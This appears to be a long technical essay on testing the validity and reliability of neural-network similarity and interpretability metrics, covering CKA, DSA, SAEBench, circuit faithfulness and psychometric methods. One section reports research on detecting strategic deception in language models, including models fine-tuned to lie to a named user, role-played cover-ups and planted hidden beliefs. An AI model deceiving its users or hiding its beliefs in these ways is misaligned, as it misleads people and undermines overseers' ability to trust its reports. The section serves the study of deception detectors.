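CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two networks have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, apart from an overall scale, and 0 if no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other.

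Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that measures of representation similarity should respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't. To test for a change that matters, they deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a deletion as detected once the measured difference exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT with different random starting points. Before any deletion, a probe could classify the sentiment of a sentence with 80 per cent accuracy.

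| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA did not detect the damage until the probe's accuracy had fallen more than halfway to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. This is probably because CKA gives most of its weight to the few directions in which activations vary most. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the distance that remains, was somewhat more sensitive.

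PWCCA, a measure based on correlations between weighted sums of neurons, detected the damage soonest but failed the other requirement. It rated the seventh layers of two copies of BERT as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer within one copy. Ding and colleagues considered this a fault because the copies differed only in their random starting points. Their assumption that such copies work alike is plausible but not certain, since many of the permutation networks that Wu and colleagues trained departed from the proposed mechanism, though they too differed only in their starting points.

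Ding and colleagues therefore replaced these intuitions with a benchmark that tests whether the differences a metric finds between networks correlate with differences in their performance. Orthogonal Procrustes did consistently well on it. But this kind of benchmark does not reward a metric for distinguishing two networks that perform equally well by different mechanisms.

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether comparisons with brain recordings could reveal how the brain is built. They replaced the recordings with activations from a network of known design and checked whether the scores could identify that design among six candidates. One score measured how well linear regression on a candidate's activations could predict each unit of the known network. On this score, the wrong design ranked highest at several layers. For example, ResNet18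 looked most like CORnet-S at some layers, although CORnet-S has recurrent connections and ResNet18 has none. On another score, CKA, the right design ranked highest in every case, sometimes by a small margin.

Neuroscientists can't expect to have an exact copy of the brain among their candidate models, so Han and colleagues left the target's own design out of the comparison and tested 12 convolutional networks against 14 transformers. The two groups' scores overlapped at almost every layer. With ResNet34 as the target, the groups' CKA scores did not differ significantly at seven layers, even though ResNet34 is convolutional.

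This is strong evidence against inferring architecture from similarity scores, but weaker evidence against inferring mechanism from them. The test grouped networks by architecture, and different architectures can learn much the same computation, as the networks for modular addition did. A high similarity score between two networks with different architectures may therefore be correct.

### Planting a one-pixel cue

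A test of mechanism needs networks that are known to solve the task in different ways. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one image network on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained further copies on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position revealed the category. The ordinary network was equally accurate with or without the pixel. The copies were perfect with it and close to chance without it, so they had learned to classify by the pixel's position and ignore the rest of the picture.

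For one copy, the researchers arranged the pixels so that categories the ordinary network represented similarly had pixels close together. On photographs containing the pixel, the RSA score between this copy and the ordinary network was about as high as between two ordinary networks. For other copies, they made the pixel positions unrelated to the ordinary network's distances, or reversed those distances so that similarly represented categories had pixels far apart. Those copies scored much lower, although they too solved the task by reading a pixel. The RSA score therefore depended on the layout of the pixels, much as metric B depends on width.

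Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from macaques' visual cortex in place of the ordinary network. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched the macaque recordings as well as a network trained on normal photographs did.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural features often line up this neatly by accident, though pixels are unlikely to. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three. A network that uses only shape and one that uses only texture could therefore have similar distances between categories. Changing the test images can reveal that two networks use different features. On photographs without the pixel, every pixel-reading copy had a low RSA score with the ordinary network.

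In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on networks for images, language and graphs. One of their six tests also plants a cue, an artificial shortcut in the training data that can reveal the right label. They trained groups of five networks, and depending on the group, the shortcut revealed the right label always, sometimes or no more often than chance. A measure does well if it rates networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups.

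For ResNet18, an image network, RSA and CKA both separated the groups perfectly. This doesn't contradict the one-pixel experiment, because Klabunde and colleagues placed the shortcuts at random in the test images and did not try to imitate another network's distances. For BERT, on a scale where 1 is perfect, RSA scored 0.47 and CKA 0.38, and none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64. A measure that passes a known-groups test on image networks may fail the same test on language models. Over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

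Small choices in preparing the data also mattered. Two versions of the Procrustes measure differ only in that one first scales the activations to a standard size. In a test of distinguishing copies of BERT trained on true labels from copies trained on random labels, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86.

Klabunde and colleagues checked that their networks behaved as intended but acknowledge that they could not fully control what the networks learned. Two networks in the same group might respond identically to the shortcut but process it differently.

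### Varying geometry and dynamics separately

Similarity scores can also separate networks that do the same thing. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons that represent a direction. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and its response is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the stimulus, or zero if the cosine is negative.

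Suppose four neurons have preferred directions of north, east, south and west. A stimulus from the north activates only the north neuron and one from the east activates only the east neuron, so the two patterns of activity have a similarity (dot product) of 0. If all four preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, a stimulus from the north activates the north-east and north-west neurons at 0.71 each, and one from the east activates the north-east and south-east neurons at 0.71 each. The patterns now share the north-east neuron, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. Either set of neurons is enough to recover any direction exactly. Whether the difference in similarity matters depends on the task. If the compass points have no special significance, a researcher could easily mistake it for a difference in mechanism.

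Recurrent networks feed their activity back into themselves at each step, so their mechanism lies largely in how activity changes over time. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry* (2023), proposed *dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA) to compare these changes:

1. Record the activity of both networks over time.
2. Convert each recording into a longer list of numbers per time step, for example by including earlier activity.
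3. For each network, find the matrix that best predicts the next step from the current one.
4. Rotate one matrix to fit the other as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference.

If A and B are the two matrices, the DSA distance is the smallest value of ‖A − QBQᵀ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q.

A researcher can test a measure such as dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) by keeping the geometry the same and varying the dynamics. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) describes such a test with three systems. One settles into either of two states, one can hold any value along a line, and one always returns to a single point. With carefully chosen inputs, all three follow the same average path. Scores based only on this path cannot separate the systems. DSA can separate them only if its settings, such as how much earlier activity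 to include, are well chosen.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, did the opposite, keeping the dynamics and changing the description. They count two systems as performing the same computation if relabelling the states of one turns it into the other. If f is one step of the first system, g is one step of the second and h is the relabelling, then

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. Taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step.

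A change of units is enough to cause trouble for DSA. Take a system with two quantities in centimetres, where at each step x becomes 0.9x + y and y becomes 0.5y. If someone measures y in millimetres instead, its value is ten times as large, and the rule for x becomes 0.9x + 0.1y. The system is the same, but its matrix has changed:

| | Entries of the matrix | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| y in centimetres | 0.9, 1, 0, 0.5 | 2.06 |
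| y in millimetres | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.5 | 1.07 |

A rotation never changes the sum of squares, so no rotation can turn one matrix into the other. DSA would therefore give a nonzero distance between a system and itself. It can also treat different systems as the same, because a rotation may align their matrices even when no relabelling connects the systems.

Godara and colleagues demonstrated the problem by relabelling versions of a simple equation, x → kx(1 − x), with a known formula. Their own measure, which tries only alignments that come from a relabelling, preserved the original pattern of distances between systems much better than DSA did. However, they gave it a family of candidate relabellings that included the right one, and nobody knows which family to search when comparing two trained networks.

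### Models trained to deceive

For some properties, researchers have no program to plant in a network and no group they can label with confidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is the main obstacle to building a metric for *strategic deception*, where a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead and a poker player who bluffs both mislead others, but only the player acts because of what the opponent will think. The researchers want to detect the player's kind of deception, so they need examples of language models that are certainly deceiving strategically.

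The available examples are ambiguous. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice probably responds automatically to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. Other examples come from fictional scenarios. One standard test casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

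A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it said it was Qwen and was very hard to convince otherwise. A researcher who labels this statement a lie may be wrong, because the model may sincerely believe it.

Training a model to deceive lets the researcher choose its behaviour but not the mechanism behind it, which a compiler would specify. If a model is fine-tuned to give Alice wrong answers and a probe detects all of them, the probe might be responding to the name, to the falsehood or to an intention to mislead. A crossed design can separate the name from the falsehood by adding a second model trained to give Alice correct answers in an unusual style. It cannot isolate the intention, because no group of models is known to have one. A failure would be equally hard to interpret, because a probe that misses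 wrong answers given without intent might still detect deliberate lies.

Researchers can instead try to plant a belief in a model by training it on many documents that treat some claim as true, and then train it to deny the claim. They still have to check that the model believes the claim, because the technique sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims. The check also gets harder as the model gets better at deception, because a model that hides its belief well won't reveal it when asked.

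A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a plan to deceive, which makes the label fairly clear. But then every positive example contains text about deception, so a detector that only recognises such text would get a perfect score. That detector could miss a model that deceived without writing down its plan.

Models trained to deceive can therefore stand in for natural cases only if the training gave them the same mechanism, which nobody can currently check. Smith and colleagues object that without confirmed natural cases, nobody can show that detectors developed on trained models work. They do not claim that these detectors will fail on natural cases.

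Behaviour can still provide some evidence. A dog that whines to be let into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it needs to go out, is probably acting from habit. Researchers can similarly change what a model has been told about its listener and see whether it still lies. They can also look for actions that contradict what a model says. For example, researchers have trained models to hold a belief about the user's gender without revealing it, and the belief still affects how the models treat the user. This is evidence of the belief that doesn't depend on the model's own account, although a model only playing a role might act the same way.

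## Repeatability, agreement and classes across many networks

Researchers seldom have networks with a known mechanism, so they often test a metric by checking whether it agrees with another metric across many ordinary networks. The agreement they can expect depends on how noisy the two metrics are.

### How noise limits a correlation

Psychologists express reliability as a number from 0 to 1, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences and not from noise:

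reliability = real variance / (real variance + noise variance).

Suppose two metrics measure exactly the same property, which has a variance of 1 across a collection of networks. One is noisy, adding noise with a variance of 1, so its reliability is 1/2, or 0.5. The other is steadier, adding noise with a variance of 0.25, so its reliability is 1/1.25, or 0.8. If the two sources of noise are unrelated, they cancel out of the covariance, which stays at 1, but they still increase each metric's own variance. The correlation is therefore

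1/√(2 × 1.25) = 0.63.

In general,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(one reliability × the other).

Statisticians call this effect *attenuation*. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* credits Charles Spearman with working out in 1904 how to correct for it. The measured correlation between these two metrics can reach only about 0.63, so a researcher who found 0.6 might wrongly think that they only partly agree.

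Testing more networks doesn't raise this limit, as *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out, but repeating the measurements does. Averaging four runs of the noisy metric cuts its noise variance to 0.25 and raises its reliability to 0.8, so the limit rises from 0.63 to 0.8.

Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, but the corrected value can be very unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, in which the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72.

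Reliability also depends on which networks the researcher compares. If the real variance were 0.1 instead of 1, the noisy metric's reliability would fall from 0.5 to 0.09, even though the metric had not changed. *The reliability paradox* describes the same problem in psychology, where tasks that consistently produce an effect can rank people poorly because the size of the effect varies too little between them.

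### An audit of autoencoder metrics

SAEBench is a standard set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran these tests five times on one autoencoder, changing only the random seed.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | As share of mean | Smallest difference to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
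| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The sae-probes test measures how well a few latents predict labels in 113 datasets, and RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher ablates the latents most associated with gender. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) ablates the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks whether probes for other professions still work.

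The last column is for comparing two autoencoders with one run each. The percentages are less useful because they depend on the mean. SCR with 500 latents and TPP with 50 have almost the same standard deviation, and TPP's percentage is higher only because its mean is close to zero. None of these figures measures reliability, because data from a single autoencoder can't show how much autoencoders differ.

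Chanin therefore trained four autoencoders of two designs and scored them throughout training. With 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores got worse as training went on. At SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, its scores got worse for two of the four autoencoders. This suggests a fault in the metrics but doesn't prove one, because training mainly improves how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, which doesn't necessarily make its latents more meaningful.

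Researchers more often compare similar autoencoders, so Chanin also trained four variants of one design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and the other three are RAVEL and sae-probes with one and with five latents. The 34 scores include the same tests at several settings, so they aren't all independent. For nine scores, including SCR at its standard setting, the best variant was different for each of the three starting points. If the best variants were picked at random, all three would differ 37.5 per cent of the time.

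The scores also agreed less about similar autoencoders, with an average rank correlation of 0.08 for the four similar variants and 0.44 for the four very different autoencoders. Attenuation could explain much of this drop, because smaller real differences make the scores less reliable, so the drop doesn't show that the scores measure different properties. Rankings of four items are also very coarse. Two random rankings of four items correlate at −0.4 or lower in 9 cases out of 24, so the correlation of −0.4 that Chanin highlights between two settings of one probing test could be due to chance.

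Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions, and compared each autoencoder's scores with how closely its learned directions matched the known ones.

| Score | Rank correlation with the match |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single directions, 16 latents | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of directions, 16 latents | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 |
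| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 |

SCR with 10 latents ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the known directions, below 11 of the trained ones, although it looks acceptable here. Sparse probing did best, partly because Chanin counted a score as successful if it tracked either of two measures of quality. One of these is whether latents are active at the right times, and sparse probing for single directions had a correlation of −0.22 with it.

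Chanin also found that SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 on altered versions of the artificial data, and argues that sampling noise can't explain such a wide range. But each altered version had only five trained autoencoders, and rank correlations among five items vary widely by chance.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

Repeatability can also be tested for circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from a set of prompts and searched for a circuit with each sample. They measured the overlap between circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average over three language models and three tasks was 0.561, which is about the overlap between two circuits of 100 connections each that share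 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, or about 89 shared connections out of 100.

In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For a common approximation of this effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would give a standard error of about 5 per cent of the mean for the exact effect and somewhat over 10 per cent for the approximation. Even these seemingly tolerable errors can change which connections a search keeps, because a connection that barely qualifies with one sample of prompts can fall below the cutoff with the next.

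Changing the search settings had larger effects. On the Greater-Than task in a small Llama model, six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts. One of these circuits had 10 connections, only 3 of which were among the 28 in the reference circuit. Overlap was also very low for indirect object identification, but every circuit for that task disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Because these circuits don't work, we can learn little about the mechanism from their differences.

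A circuit's faithfulness score needs a margin of error too. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies a standard bound to scores between 0 and 1. With 95 per cent confidence, the average of n tests is within

√(ln 40 / 2n)

of its true value. For 100 tests this is 0.14, and narrowing it to 0.05 takes 738 tests. The bound is cautious, but it holds only if researchers fix the number of tests beforehand. If they keep checking and stop when the result looks good, they need a wider margin, which Asiaee also provides.

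### Choosing how to ablate and compare

Testing on more prompts doesn't show which ablation to use, and that choice also affected how often Geng and colleagues found circuits misranked. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, which originally recovered 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the median recovery rose well above 100 per cent.

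A circuit's score even depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 points on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first gave substantially higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit.

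Miller and colleagues also examined a small compiled network that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input, so replacing its signal with one from another input (resampling) changes nothing. Replacing the signal with zero (zero ablation) destroys the information. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. An earlier study had judged search methods that use resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the three methods to work on connections, then judged them all against the resampling circuit, and all three recovered it perfectly.

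Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, asked whether two transformers shared a circuit. Both had learned to choose the next step in short logical proofs, but one had 75 per cent of its weights fixed at zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each network's extracted circuit. The average overlap between the lists was 0.666, or about eight heads out of ten.

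However, many heads were tied, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in the network, which favoured the same heads in both. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, using the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, roughly one shared head in every two comparisons.

This low overlap doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, either. Renumbering the heads within a layer doesn't change what a transformer computes, so two separately trained networks could work identically and share no head numbers. Sheng and Fu also grouped connections by features such as layer and component type, then compared the groups. The overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance, though it exceeded chance when the second network had a different share of its weights fixed at zero.

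Chance overlap can also be high. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from the same network twice, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, which is around the minimum that Méloux and colleagues suggest. But in the sparse network, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so an overlap figure is hard to interpret without this baseline.

The kind of circuit extracted also matters. Sheng and Fu extracted a compact circuit, a broader one that included surrounding components, and one that kept the prediction loss after ablation below a set limit. They ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits. For the third kind of circuit, raising the loss limit from 0.04 to 0.08 changed the ranking. A claim that one training condition produces larger circuits than another can therefore depend on how much loss the researcher allows.

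### Agreement that comes from shared methods

The attenuation formula assumes that the noise in one metric is unrelated to the noise in the other. Suppose two metrics measure unrelated properties, each with a reliability of 0.5, and all their noise comes from the choice of prompts. If a researcher scores both on the same prompts and the noise affects them equally, the metrics will correlate at 0.5. Spearman's correction would divide this by √(0.5 × 0.5), giving a correlation of 1 between two unrelated properties.

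Different metrics can also miss the same flaw. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working autoencoder so that each latent pointed in the wrong direction.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |

The broken autoencoder does as well as the original on the top three scores, because they depend only on the encoder. RAVEL uses the decoder to edit the model, so it detects the damage.

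Metrics for saliency maps have had similar problems. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) used reliability checks from psychology to test whether a metric ranks several saliency methods in the same order from one image to the next. One metric deletes the pixels that a map marks as most relevant and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. Another deletes the least relevant pixels first, which should hardly affect confidence if the map is good. Agreement between images never exceeded 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the customary minimum of 0.65. The two metrics also ranked the methods in opposite orders, and an edge detector that ignores the classifier did best on the second.

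For one saliency method, SHAP, the two metrics nevertheless correlated at 0.77 across images. A high score is good on one metric and bad on the other, so if these are raw scores, the correlation doesn't show that the metrics agree about the maps. A more likely explanation is that the classifier loses confidence in some images no matter which pixels are missing.

Tomsett and colleagues also note that two saliency methods with different names were mathematically equivalent for their classifier, so agreement between them would not be evidence that either is right. Researchers can make agreement informative by scoring the metrics on separate sets of prompts or images and choosing metrics that intervene on different parts of the network.

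### Classes or a continuum

Even a reliable metric that agrees with others may not divide networks into natural classes. Suppose 1,000 networks have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a researcher divides them at 0.6. The two groups average 0.3 and 0.8, but networks at 0.59 and 0.61 fall into different classes despite having nearly equal scores. If repeated measurements have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 11 per cent of the networks will change class when the researcher measures them again. Zhong and colleagues saw a fairly sharp change in scores as they raised the attention rate, but such a change may mean only that the score is more sensitive to that rate over part of its range.

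A histogram with two peaks is better evidence of separate classes, but real classes don't always produce one. Two equally common classes with bell-shaped scores of equal spread merge into one peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A continuum can also produce two peaks. This can happen if networks vary continuously in how much they rely on a component, but accuracy after ablation stays near 100 per cent until reliance reaches some level and then drops to chance. Most scores will then be near 100 per cent or near chance. Méloux and colleagues sometimes found two peaks in the overlaps between circuits from a single network, GPT-2 small. They suggest that the network may have several valid circuits, or that a few borderline connections may be responsible.

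*Mixture models* treat the scores as a blend of several bell curves and estimate the centre, spread and share of each. The researcher checks whether two curves fit better than one, after a penalty for the extra parameters. Two curves often fit better even when there are no classes, because they can match a single lopsided distribution more closely than one bell curve can, so the researcher should also try a single lopsided curve.

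Paul Meehl, who wrote the 1955 paper on construct validity with Cronbach, later helped develop *taxometric* methods, which look for classes in the relationships between several scores. In the method called MAXCOV, the researcher sorts the cases by one score and calculates the covariance of two others within each narrow range. If the scores are related only because they all differ between two classes, the covariance in a range is

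p(1 − p) × D₁ × D₂,

where p is the share of cases from one class, and D₁ and D₂ are the gaps between the classes' means on the other two scores. With gaps of 0.4 and 0.5, the covariance is 0.018 where p is 10 or 90 per cent and 0.05 where the classes are equally mixed. Classes therefore produce a peak, while a continuum tends to produce a flat curve.

Another method, MAMBAC, moves a cut-off along one score and compares the mean of another score above and below it. According to *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, the resulting curve has a peak if there are classes and is bowl-shaped if there are not. A third method, L-Mode, combines the scores into one factor and looks for two peaks in its distribution.

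Lopsided scores can produce false peaks here too, according to *Pothead or pot smoker?*. Researchers therefore simulate data with and without classes, matching the shape of the real scores, and calculate which simulation the real curve resembles more. The index runs from 0 for a continuum to 1 for classes, and *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits* treats values from 0.4 to 0.6 as ambiguous. In *Dimensional psychotic experiences in adolescence*, the index was 0.14 with MAXCOV and 0.19 with L-Mode, which suggests a continuum. When the researchers assumed that a class would contain 7 per cent of people, the values rose to 0.32 and 0.41, which put the L-Mode result in the ambiguous range.

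A researcher could apply these methods to several hundred networks trained on modular addition, using distance irrelevance, gradient symmetricity and phase alignment as the three scores. One difficulty is that the phases probably affect all three, so the scores could be related even within a class. Another is that mixing architectures could be enough to produce a peak, just as mixing two kinds of computer would produce two clumps of response times.

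### Correlations created by pooling

Mixing architectures can also make two unrelated metrics look as if they agree. The table gives the scores of eight hypothetical networks.

| Architecture | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 |

Within each architecture, a network's score on one metric doesn't help predict its score on the other, so the correlation is exactly 0, but across all eight networks it is 0.8. The pooled covariance is the average covariance within architectures plus the covariance of the architectures' mean scores, and here all of it comes from the means. Architecture B might score higher on one metric because it is wider and on the other because it is more accurate.

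Similarly, on one version of the artificial data in Chanin's audit, sparse probing correlated with true quality at 0.68 across nine autoencoders, but at 0 across the five ordinary trained ones. The other four were three deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one. Pooling could also partly explain the average agreement of 0.44 between SAEBench scores, which came from autoencoders of two designs. Pooling can even reverse a correlation, as it could for shape bias and accuracy in image classifiers.

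One remedy is to calculate the correlation within each architecture. This works only if networks of the same architecture differ in mechanism, since otherwise a valid metric has nothing to detect. Even then, attenuation can hide real agreement. Suppose two metrics measure the same property, each with a reliability of 0.8 across all the networks, and the property's variance is only a tenth as large within an architecture. Both reliabilities and the expected correlation then fall to 0.29 within that architecture. Averaging ten independent runs per network would bring the expected correlation back to 0.8. If pooling had created the original correlation, as in the table, extra runs would leave the correlation within each architecture at 0.

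## The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two metrics can agree within every architecture and still be wrong in the same way, for instance because both rely on gradients. Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to detect this kind of agreement. The researcher measures at least two properties, called *traits*, by at least two methods each, and correlates every score with every other. A score is suspect if it correlates more strongly with a different trait measured by the same method than with the same trait measured by another method.

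### Mechanical and electrical facts

One of their examples comes from tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each given once with verbal questions and once with pictures.

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictures | Electrical, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictures | **0.61** | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
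| Electrical, pictures | 0.49 | **0.51** | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. The top left and bottom right corners are the *monomethod blocks*, which contain the correlations between scores from a single method. The bottom left corner is the *heteromethod block*, which contains the correlations between scores from different methods. Its diagonal, in bold, is the *validity diagonal*, which contains the correlations between two measurements of the same trait.

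Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. The correlations on the validity diagonal should be well above zero.
2. Each should be higher than the other correlations in its row and column of the heteromethod block, where both trait and method differ.
3. Each should be higher than the correlations between that trait and other traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with each other in every block.

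The first criterion is about convergent validity and the rest are about discriminant validity. The knowledge tests meet the first two, though electrical knowledge only narrowly meets the second (0.51 against 0.49). They fail the third because the same-trait correlations across methods, 0.61 and 0.51, are both lower than the same-method correlations of 0.63 and 0.64. The fourth needs at least three traits, since two traits form only one pair and there is no pattern to compare.

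Scores that share neither trait nor method correlate at 0.47 on average. Sharing only a trait raises this to 0.56, and sharing only a method raises it to about 0.64. The 0.47 correlation could reflect real competence, such as experience in a workshop that taught both subjects, or something common to both kinds of test, such as the multiple-choice format. Campbell and Fiske say it will remain uninterpretable until someone adds methods and traits that differ more.

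The validity correlation is lower for electrical knowledge, at 0.51 against 0.61, probably because its tests are less reliable. Spearman's correction for unreliability raises the two correlations to 0.74 and 0.71.

Most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected contained more method variance than trait variance. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. Each rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait.

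### Two invented matrices

Suppose a researcher scores many networks for reliance on a mechanism X and for *output confidence*, how strongly a network favours its chosen answer. They measure both traits with gradients and by ablation. For confidence, the gradient score could be how little the answer's probability changes when the input shifts slightly, and the ablation score could be how many components they can delete before the answer changes. The correlations in the table are invented.

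| Scores compared | Matrix A | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism X by both methods | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Confidence by both methods | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| X and confidence, both by gradients | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| X and confidence, both by ablation | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| X by gradients, confidence by ablation | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| X by ablation, confidence by gradients | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Matrix A easily meets the first three criteria. Matrix B meets the first two, since 0.30 is above zero and above 0.20, but it fails the third because sharing a trait adds only 0.10 to the correlation between two scores, while sharing a method adds 0.50. A researcher who had measured only mechanism X would have seen a single correlation of 0.30, which is highly significant with 200 networks, and might have reported modest convergent validity.

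The *heterotrait-monotrait ratio* condenses the comparison into one number:

ratio = average correlation between different traits / √(product of the two same-trait correlations).

For matrix A, the average of the four correlations between different traits is 0.20, and √(0.70 × 0.65) is about 0.67, so the ratio is 0.30. For matrix B, the ratio is 0.45/0.30, or 1.5. If all the scores were equally good and the methods had no effect, the ratio would estimate the noise-free correlation between the traits. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so those assumptions cannot both hold for matrix B. Researchers commonly treat a ratio above 0.85 or 0.90 as a warning, and the knowledge tests have a ratio of 0.99.

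The ratio can't identify the cause of a failure. If all four cross-trait correlations in matrix B were 0.45, the ratio would still be 1.5, but sharing a method would make no difference. The ratio also depends on which correlations are averaged. Averaging only the pairs that differ in both trait and method would give ratios of 0.19 for matrix A and 0.67 for matrix B, so matrix B would pass.

### How many networks a matrix needs

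A correlation of 0.6 across 25 networks has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.80. The criteria are even harder to test, because they compare two correlations that each have sampling error. In matrix A, the gap between 0.70 and 0.30 is only about 1.9 standard errors with 25 networks. A researcher needs roughly 240 networks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 0.5 and 0.3.

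In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) measured five traits of language models using three methods. Each model answered a questionnaire about its own behaviour, and then 151 people and a group of three language models rated its replies to ordinary requests. One trait was responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user.

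| Methods compared for responsiveness | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and model judges | 0.53 | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| Questionnaire and people | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| People and model judges | 0.59 | 0.06 to 0.86 |

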